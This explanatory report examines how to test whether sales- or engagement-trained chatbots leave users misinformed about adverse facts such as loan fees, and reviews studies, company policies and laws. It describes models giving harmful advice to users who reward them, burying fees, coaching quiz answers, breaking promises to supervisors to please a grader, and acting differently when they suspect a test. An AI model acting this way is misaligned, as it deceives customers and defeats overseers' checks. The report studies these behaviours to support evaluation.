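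An overall figure can hide poor understanding among some users, and chatbots make this a bigger problem because they can write differently for different people. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a trained model gave harmful advice only to the users who rewarded it. Suppose a lender's assistant played down the fee for one borrower in ten, and the share of those borrowers who understood it fell from 60% to 20% while everyone else's understanding stayed the same. The overall figure would fall by only 4 points, and detecting that would take about 2,400 users in each comparison group. If the evaluator knew which borrowers to test, a couple of dozen per group would be enough.

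Evaluators should recruit extra people from groups that might be at risk, as the FDA did when it planned for 30% of its naloxone sample to have low literacy. But they may guess wrong about who is at risk. In the mortgage test, borrowers who had used subprime lenders answered 59.6% of questions correctly with the official forms, only slightly less than the 62.0% for other borrowers.

Prior knowledge can make a poor disclosure look effective. Among people who had heard of naloxone before the study, 92.5% knew to call 911 immediately, compared with 87.7% of those who hadn't. Random assignment keeps a comparison between two chatbots fair because each gets a similar share of well-informed users, but prior knowledge can still inflate a chatbot's score against a fixed target. If 30% of borrowers would expect a fee of about $240 without any disclosure, a chatbot that reaches 60% has informed far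 fewer people than its score suggests. An evaluator could measure that baseline with a third group whose assistant never mentions the fee, as long as those participants are told the truth afterwards.

### Long conversations

A borrower might understand the fee when the assistant states it, then forget it during the next 20 messages about moving dates and monthly budgets. A single test at the end can't distinguish this from a disclosure she never understood. Asking her about the fee halfway through would remind her of it and bias the final test.

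The evaluator can instead assign people at random to different stopping points. One group answers the questions straight after the disclosure, and another answers at the end of the full conversation. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second know about the fee, something in the later messages probably undid the disclosure. Detecting that drop takes 385 people at each stopping point, so comparing two chatbots would take 1,540 in all.

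## How can an evaluator tell whether training caused the failure?

Suppose an evaluator tests a lender's sales-trained assistant and finds that only 40% of borrowers know about the early-repayment fee after the chat. Training may not be the cause. Many borrowers misread even Lacko and Pappalardo's clearer mortgage form, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect many good-faith disclosures to fail. To attribute the result to training, the evaluator needs to know how many borrowers would have understood the fee if the lender had trained the assistant differently, or not at all.

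### Three versions of one model

The simplest comparison is between the sales-trained model and a copy saved just before that training. The evaluator gives both models the same loan terms, instructions and software, and randomly assigns each borrower to one of them. If borrowers understand the terms less well with the sales-trained model, and chance can't explain the difference, something in the training caused it.

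In offline tests of selling, Tannenbaum compared Javo with its starting model, Qwen3-32B, and called that model the "key control". Without it, an evaluator couldn't tell whether Javo beat another company's model because of its training or because it had a better starting point. The live trial had this weakness because it compared Javo with GPT-5.2, whose instructions included extra sales advice. Javo's lower rate of unsupported claims in the trial may therefore have little to do with its sales training.

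Training of any kind can change how a model discloses risks, as Han's experiment with a terse Korean style showed. The evaluator therefore needs a third version of the model, trained for the same time on a signal unrelated to sales. One option is to reuse the sales conversations but shuffle the labels that mark which message did better. But shuffled labels don't push the model in a consistent direction, so it may barely change. Rewarding something harmless, such as consistent spelling, may be a better match. Rewarding short replies would be a bad choice because it could itself cause the model to omit warnings.

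Each version of the model should write the fee disclosure itself in some chats, while in others the software displays a fixed sentence. Suppose sales training lowers understanding of the fee from 60% to 40% when the model writes the disclosure, but only from 60% to 52% with the fixed sentence. The conversation around the disclosure would account for roughly 8 of the 20 points, and the model's wording and placement of the fee for the rest.

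The result of one training run could also be a fluke. An evaluator can measure one model's behavior precisely across thousands of borrowers, but another model trained the same way may behave differently. A claim about sales training in general requires several training runs.

### The gap between favourable and adverse facts

If people understand the fee less well, the model may have become worse at explaining everything. The evaluator can check this by also asking them about facts that encourage the sale, such as the fixed monthly payment. In this invented example, the control model is the one trained on an unrelated signal.

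| Borrowers who understand | Starting model | Sales-trained model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable facts | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Adverse facts | 60% | 40% | 57% |
| Gap | 20 points | 42 points | 21 points |

Sales training widens the gap by

(82 − 40) − (80 − 60) = 22 points

A general loss of clarity would lower both figures. If each fell by 15 points, the gap would stay at 20. The control model's gap widens by 1 point, so about 21 of the 22 points come from the sales signal rather than from further training itself. Another check is to ask about a fact that doesn't affect sales, such as the name of the lender's regulator, because Willis's account predicts no change there.

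Percentage points can mislead when one kind of fact is much easier to understand than the other. Suppose a model becomes vaguer about everything and halves the odds that a borrower understands any fact. Understanding of a favourable fact might fall from 95% to about 90%, and understanding of an adverse fact from 60% to 43%. The gap widens by almost 13 points, although the model hasn't slanted anything. The evaluator should therefore compare odds as well. In the table, sales training multiplies the odds of understanding a favourable fact by 1.14 and an adverse fact by 0.44, so the slant is still present when measured in odds.

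It also helps to have the model explain the same fact to a borrower it hurts and to one it benefits. For example, if a loan's early repayment fee ends after three years, a borrower who repays next year will owe it, but one who repays in year four won't. If sales training makes the model's explanation harder to understand only for the borrower who will owe the fee, the difficulty of the rule can't be the reason.

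Detecting a change in the gap takes more borrowers than detecting a fall of the same size on one question. If each borrower answers one question of each kind, about 130 borrowers per version would usually be enough to detect a 22-point widening. Detecting a 10-point widening would take about 640 per version, compared with 385 for a 10-point fall on one question. The figures for the gap assume that a borrower's two answers are unrelated. Attentive borrowers tend to get both right, which would reduce the number needed.

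### A paired audit of travel advice

No published study has run this full design, but *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a working audit based on a similar comparison. A small Qwen model, told to "maximize platform commission", played a travel agent and wrote messages recommending travel packages. Liu compared each message with a plain template that gave the package, price, commission rate and extras. A second model played the traveller and read both versions of each offer.

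The traveller model rated how well the offer seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, how risky the offer seemed and how urgent. A fixed formula then made the decision. It took the package's value to the traveller minus its price, and added

budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The traveller accepted if the total reached a set share of the budget. With a larger Qwen model as the traveller, acceptance was 56.6% with the agent's message and 49.0% with the template, a difference of 7.69 points across 143 pairs. The message changed the decision in 13 pairs, to acceptance in 12 and to rejection in one. If the two texts were equally persuasive, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 1,000.

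With a Llama model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance. A larger sample of 270 pairs showed a difference of 3.0 points, which was probably not due to chance.

The pairing is a good idea, but Liu's suggested figure for a compliance report, 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, calls for caution. The sample contained only offers close to the traveller's limit, where a small push could change the decision, so the rate in ordinary sessions would probably be lower. The effect size also changes when the analysis keeps all 409 repeated encounters instead of merging them into 143 pairs. In addition, the agent refused to recommend anything or hedged in 55.9% of its messages, far above Liu's own limit of 20%.

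The template also differed from the agent's messages in length and always disclosed the commission, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sales language. Liu's single-author study used small models and no human participants. It gave the agent a commercial prompt but no commercial training, and it measured acceptance rather than understanding. An evaluator could adapt the method by comparing messages from a model before and after sales training, and by asking recipients about the fee instead of asking them for a decision.

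### Can language models stand in for readers?

Simulated readers are inexpensive, and they make it easy to compare two replies using the same reader. A real borrower who has read the plain reply already knows about the fee when she reads the soft one, but an evaluator can show a model each reply without the other in its context.

Even then, the model simulating the user may not play the same person each time. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated user's unstated traits can change with the conversation. A model told to play a 30-year-old man might play a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical language, and someone less active when the coach speaks generally. Similarly, a precise fee disclosure might lead the model to play a careful borrower. The evaluator would then be comparing different borrowers as well as different replies.

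Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated users about things that the conversation can't have changed. If 60% of simulated borrowers who got the plain reply say they have had a loan before, but only 45% of those who got the soft one do, the comparison between the replies is unreliable. Specifying relevant traits in advance reduced the problem in their tests, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

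The choice of simulated customer can also change the result. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models as salespeople on a benchmark called SalesLLM, using two simulated customers, GPT-4o and a smaller model trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24 in English and 0.57 in Chinese. One model, GLM-4-9B, ranked eighth in Chinese with GPT-4o as the customer and first with the smaller model. The benchmark's scores correlated at 0.86 with human ratings, but people rated finished conversations, so the agreement supports the scoring without showing that the simulated customers were realistic.

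Comparing one model before and after training may give more stable results than ranking different models. On the same benchmark in English, Tannenbaum found that Javo's full training raised its score by 1.28 points with the trained customer and 1.27 with GPT-4o as the customer. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model, and the score measures selling rather than disclosure.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 374 of 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, one model wrote the customer's next message, and another classified both that message and the real one. The simulator closely matched customers who eventually bought. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulator instead made these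 customers seem to be considering the purchase. Telling it that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced its average error but did little to make it disengage in the right conversations.

A simulated borrower with the same flaw might keep asking about costs until the assistant stated the fee clearly, so the test would miss a failure that affects real customers. The simulated borrower may also use knowledge that a real one would lack. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) notes that simulators have trouble staying within limits on their knowledge. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that ordinary prompted simulators have no mechanism for updating what the user understands.

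A fixed correction is unlikely to solve this because the error can go in either direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that simulated users were too cooperative and inflated AI agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

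To validate simulated readers, an evaluator would have to give people and simulators the same replies and the same comprehension questions. Besides matching people's average scores, the simulators should reproduce the drop in understanding from the plain to the soft replies, separately for favourable and adverse facts, and make the same mistakes, such as concluding that repayment is free. The test should include replies from sales-trained models, because a simulator that works on ordinary text may fail on text that training has selected for its effect on customers. The evaluator should also report results separately for people who missed the fee, as Chen did for buyers and non-buyers. Until someone does this, simulated readers are best used to choose which replies to test on people.

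### Auditing without the earlier model

A regulator or consumer group usually can't obtain the model from before its sales training. If the evaluator can change the system prompt, they can compare replies with and without a commercial goal in the prompt, as Giannouris and colleagues did. This comparison will understate the problem if training has made the model slant its wording even when the prompt contains no commercial goal.

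An auditor who can only chat with the assistant can have testers pose as customers with different plans. For example, one tester says she will repay a loan next year, and another says he will repay it in year four, when the early repayment fee no longer applies. A helpful assistant should explain the fee at least as clearly to her, because only she would have to pay it. If, over many such pairs, the assistant plainly tells him that repayment will be free but gives her only a vague reassurance, clumsy writing is unlikely to explain the difference.

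Sometimes a company starts from a public model. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, for example, give it a website's published terms and the same customer messages, and compare its replies with Javo's. The auditor can also repeat the conversations every month and check whether the two models' replies differ more after an update.

These methods can show that a product treats unwelcome facts differently, but they can't show whether the cause is sales training or the company's instructions, filters or other training. A regulator may not need to know the cause, since US deception law concerns the effect on consumers. A company that wants to fix the problem does need to know, because rewriting the instructions may not remove a trained behavior.

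### Does it matter what the model is trying to do?

The before-and-after comparison works whether or not a model has anything like an intention, but a model's aims could make the results less reliable. A model that explains the fee clearly only when it expects someone to check could pass an evaluation and still mislead real customers.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty.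 The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

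The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In separate tests of coding style, the grader's preferences also became more influential during training, while the way the model handled conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. The later versions are therefore less likely to have simply become more responsive to any document. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it doesn't establish that sales training has the same effect.

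A lender could adapt the experiment by using documents to teach one copy of its assistant that auditors only check whether the fee is mentioned, and another copy that auditors ask borrowers what they would pay. If only the second copy explained the fee clearly, that would be strong evidence that the model tailors its disclosures to how it expects them to be checked. If both copies explained it equally badly, the model could still have learned misleading wording from training that rewarded sales, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about reward.

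The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. They picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. If a sales-trained model recognised tests more often than its starting model did, comparing the two would underestimate the harm.

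An evaluator can make the assistant less likely to respond to the test itself by starting from real conversations, with the customers' permission. Each version of the model receives a conversation up to the point where it must disclose the fee, then writes the next message. Recruited borrowers read the conversation with that message and answer the questions. If the assistant explains the fee more clearly in the evaluator's invented chats than in comparable real ones, it may be responding to the test.

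## What would make AI systems inform users as well as comply?

If a company can measure whether users understand a disclosure, it can train its model on the result. Companies can also deliver the disclosure without relying on the model, or stop training the model on engagement and sales. Regulators can require proof that users understand disclosures or ban particular behaviour, and users can protect themselves. No known study has compared these remedies on a model trained to sell.

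### Rewarding understanding

In the invented example of plain and buried fees, the reward was the purchase rate alone. The lender could instead quiz a random sample of borrowers after their chats and train on

reward = purchase rate + w × share who understand the fee

The weight w sets how much a borrower's understanding is worth compared with a sale. With w = 0.08, the plain reply earns 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.156, and the buried one earns 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.156. Burying the fee no longer pays, so training keeps the original mix of 80% plain replies and 20% buried ones. Other weights give other results, with β = 0.02 throughout:

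| w | Buried replies | Customers who buy | Customers who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 12.6% | 38% |
| 0.04 | 40% | 11.6% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 10.8% | 60% |
| 0.16 | 3% | 10.1% | 68% |

The break-even weight is 0.08 because the lender loses an average of 0.08 sales for each customer who understands the fee. A smaller weight leaves some pressure to obscure the fee, and a larger one makes the model clearer than it was before training.

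A weight that works on average can fail for the people the fee hurts most. Suppose that understanding the fee lowers the purchase rate by 20 points among borrowers who plan to repay early. With w = 0.08, burying the fee in their chats still earns 0.06 more reward than explaining it clearly. If the model can recognise these borrowers, that difference is enough to raise the share of replies to them that bury the fee from 20% to 83%. A cautious lender would therefore set the weight well above the average break-even point.

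The model might also learn to coach borrowers for the quiz. It could end a soft reply with "If anyone asks, the early-repayment fee is about $240", and a borrower could then pick the right amount without realising that she will have to pay it. Questions about a new case, such as a friend who repays after four years, are harder to coach for, because a model that prepares borrowers for any such question has more or less taught them the rule.

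Measuring borrowers' understanding is expensive, and those who agree to a quiz may be more attentive than the rest. The lender would probably train a second model to predict understanding from chat text, and the assistant could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Simulated listeners, which Abdulhai and colleagues used to train a model to deceive less, would be cheaper than quizzing borrowers but less realistic.

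The lender also has to want the result. It loses about 18 sales per 1,000 customers by moving from w = 0 to w = 0.08. Loyal customers might make up for some of that loss, as they did for the bank that showed the drawbacks of its credit cards, but a lender with only one loan to offer may never benefit.

### Fixed text and separate steps

The lender can also write the disclosure itself and have its software display it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for advertising. The chatbot writes its answer without ads. The system then runs an auction among ads that companies submitted in advance and inserts the winners between passages of the answer, without changing either text. Ads usually stay the same for weeks, so the chatbot's operator can screen them before anyone sees them and label each one. If a model blends ads into its own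 answer instead, readers may not recognise them, and the model may invent claims about the product.

A lender could treat its fee notice the same way. It would test one version on borrowers, then show that version to every later borrower, with software filling in each person's figure. Xu and colleagues also use a language model to score how well an ad suits each gap in the answer, and its scores correlated at about 0.66 with people's average ratings. The lender could use a similar score to place the fee notice next to the discussion of repayment. But Xu and colleagues want ads that don't disrupt reading, and a warning sometimes needs to interrupt the reader.

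Even when the wording of a disclosure is fixed, the model still controls what it says before and after it. In the bookshop experiment, "Sponsored" labels did little to counter a persuasive chatbot. A lender's model could learn to introduce the notice with "You'll see some standard wording below", which is true but encourages the borrower to skip the notice. So the lender has to test the notice in real conversations, and retest it whenever it retrains the model.

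A step separate from the conversation is harder for the assistant to undermine. The software could pause the chat, ask the borrower what it would cost to pay off the loan next year, and show the application link only after she answers correctly. The models in Huyut's simulated bank enforced a rule like this almost perfectly in most set-ups. Because StubHub's customers spent more when the fee appeared late, the question should come before the borrower fills in any forms. It should also appear outside the chat, where the assistant can't supply the answer.

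Operators should exempt required disclosures from any automatic editing so that their fixed wording doesn't change. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now automatically change advertisers' headlines and translate their text to make ads more relevant. If clicks guide such changes, the rewriting tool reintroduces the pressure for engagement that an operator removed from the model.

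### What companies say about engagement and advertising

Companies could avoid the problem by not training on engagement or sales at all. Some have made public promises that come close to this.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's principles in January, before it showed any ads. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The second promise is narrow because it doesn't mention return visits or user approval, and the sycophantic update of April 2025 involved a reward for approval. OpenAI also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but that statement doesn't specify how it measures helpfulness.

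Advertising on ChatGPT has grown quickly since then. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), annualised ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August, and most campaigns paid per click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. The post repeats the promise about answers and refers to the principles in general, but it doesn't restate the one about time spent.

OpenAI has also described how it keeps ads and answers apart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply while another, which includes a specially trained language model, reads the conversation and nominates ads. This removes the most direct way for an advertiser to affect an answer. Advertising could still affect answers less directly, because longer and more frequent conversations give the company more places to put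 ads.

The promise about answers doesn't clearly cover a newer product. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking on the sponsoring business's ad. If anyone trains these agents to increase purchases, the agents will be in the same position as the lender's assistant, whatever happens to ChatGPT's own answers.

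Anthropic has ruled out ads and sponsored answers, and says it will explain its reasons if it ever changes the policy. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The policy does not cover the signals Anthropic uses in training. Subscriptions also reward a company for keeping customers pleased, so a business without ads can still have a reason to train on approval.

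Meta and Google depend heavily on advertising. Nie and colleagues' paper on Meta's chat characters describes engagement as the main reward. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise their ads. Google places ads in its search engine's AI summaries, but this doesn't show what Google rewards when it trains its models.

Outsiders can check some of this. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. Researchers could also put the same questions to accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. But both kinds of account may use the same model, in which case the comparison would not show how training changed the answers. Nobody outside a company can see which signals went into the reward used in training.

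Companies' own figures can't show whether disclosures inform users. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had not affected the company's measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. But users who didn't notice a commercial influence would also keep trusting the chatbot and leave the ads alone. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests that regulators require regular independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model. Such audits could inspect the reward used to train the model.

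Relying on a company's voluntary promise is risky because the company can rewrite it as its business changes. In its first ad test, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it had begun accepting some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules since March. Some of these changes may be sensible.

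Return visits and thumbs-up clicks carry information about whether an assistant is useful, so a company that ignores them may build a worse one. Ignoring them would not make disclosures effective either. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, many users would still miss a fee even if the model's training did not reward hiding it.

### Requiring proof of understanding

Willis argues in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015) that a company should have to show that enough of its customers understand the important facts about what they have bought. Independent examiners would test real customers. The company could inform customers in whatever way worked, or change the product. For example, a lender that struggled to explain an early-repayment fee might find it cheaper to drop the fee.

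The result depends heavily on whom the examiners test. In the invented example, 70% of the customers who get the plain reply understand the fee, but only 53% of those who then take the loan do, because understanding the fee puts people off. If the law required 80% of borrowers to understand the fee, about 89% of everyone who chatted with the assistant would have to understand it. Even the plain reply would fall short, and the lender would have to explain the fee better, add a separate step or drop the fee.

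The UK has a looser version of this rule. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, has required financial companies under its Consumer Duty to communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand and to equip them to make informed decisions. Companies must test communications where appropriate and monitor how well they work afterwards. The duty covers a lender's chatbot as well as its letters. But the FCA sets no general pass mark, and each company largely decides what to test and how.

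Early results show that firms can reduce a duty to produce good outcomes to paperwork. In a 2024 review of larger insurers, the FCA found that many focused on whether they had completed their processes rather than on what happened to customers. This suggests that a regulator needs to ask for the test results themselves. The review looked at how insurers monitored outcomes and did not compare customers' knowledge before and after the duty began, so it doesn't show whether their understanding improved.

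A fixed pass mark for comprehension could also lead a company to raise its score by choosing its customers. Suppose 48% of a lender's applicants who read poorly understand the fee, compared with 88% of other applicants. If poor readers make up a fifth of applicants, the overall score is 80%. The lender could meet a pass mark of 85% by turning poor readers away, without improving its disclosure. Some of them would be better off without the loan, but others would lose access to credit they could afford. Testing everyone who starts a chat and publishing separate results for people with low literacy would make this tactic easier to detect.

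Companies could also choose an easy test or teach borrowers the answers, as a model might. Independent examiners who change the questions would reduce both problems but add to the expense. A large bank could spread the cost of testing a few hundred borrowers after each retraining over many thousands of loans. A small credit union has fewer loans to spread it over and might decide to keep its printed form.

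### New York's ban on unsafe features

Some legislators have moved from requiring notices to banning behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law on 28 October 2026 that bars chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with users under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has human emotions, that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", or that encourage a child to keep conversations secret. It also covers outputs that optimise engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

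A ban like this can catch behaviour that a notice rule misses. Suppose a companion chatbot reminds a teenager every three hours that it isn't human, then tells her how much it missed her. It complies with the state's earlier reminder law but would probably break the new one. Under the new law, a chatbot also counts as misleading minors about being a machine if its outputs could deceive them, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so correct wording alone would not be enough.

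The engagement clause may be the hardest to enforce. An investigator can rarely tell from one reply whether a model was optimising for engagement, and an operator with weak guardrails has less to override. The flattery clause, by contrast, is broad. Popular AI (2026) notes in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final version drops that condition, so even "That's a smart question" might count.

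Broad bans can also suppress useful information. The law restricts a chatbot's use of personal details that a child mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child.

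California has taken a more procedural approach. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that a law California signed in September requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa adds that California generally requires "reasonable measures", whereas New York's wording may expose a company to liability for a single bad reply. California's rule is easier for a careful company to follow, but it is also easier to satisfy with paperwork.

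A model that can't use one tactic may find another, as the booking assistant did when Williams and colleagues filtered out its lies. A chatbot barred from flattering teenagers could learn to end every answer with a cliffhanger. The law lets the attorney general add that to the list of banned tactics if it simulates companionship or deceives minors.

The borrower is an adult, so the New York law doesn't protect her. Like most earlier chatbot laws, it also exempts customer-service bots that can't discuss anything else. The existing ban on abusive financial practices is more relevant to her case. Gillis and colleagues explain that it also covers companies that take unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, or of her reasonable reliance on them to act in her interests. An assistant that presents itself as a helpful adviser encourages that kind of reliance.

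State consumer laws offer less certain protection. Every state bans deceptive practices, but seven states' laws exempt most lenders, according to Gillis and colleagues. State consumer laws can still apply to AI companies. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

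### Tools for users

Users can get more useful answers by asking specific questions, without waiting for companies or regulators to act. In Maier and colleagues' tests, asking for a neutral comparison table and the cheapest suitable option almost eliminated sponsored flight recommendations. The borrower could ask, "What will I pay in total if I clear this loan in 14 months?" A truthful assistant could hardly answer that with reassurance about other customers.

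She could also paste the lender's reply and the loan terms into a second chatbot that has no stake in the sale, and ask what the reply leaves out. This would work best when the reply omits or softens a fact that appears in the terms. The second chatbot can also make mistakes. The model in Elangovan and colleagues' browser extension agreed with the researchers only 75% of the time about whether a conversation contained a problem.

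Some users can opt out of ads, which are one source of the commercial incentive. ChatGPT's free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, and subscribers to the more expensive plans don't see them. This removes the ads but doesn't necessarily change the model, and people with little money are the least likely to opt out.

All of these tools depend on the user suspecting that something is missing. A borrower who reads and believes that most customers never pay a fee has no reason to ask about fees or seek a second opinion. Children, people in a financial emergency, people who read with difficulty and people who know little about AI are also unlikely to check.

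A checking tool that ran automatically in a browser or phone would reach more of these people. The company supplying it could have no stake in the sale, and users would have to give the tool access to private conversations about their money or health. The tool would also have to give few warnings, because people who get too many unhelpful ones may stop reading them, including any about a fee.
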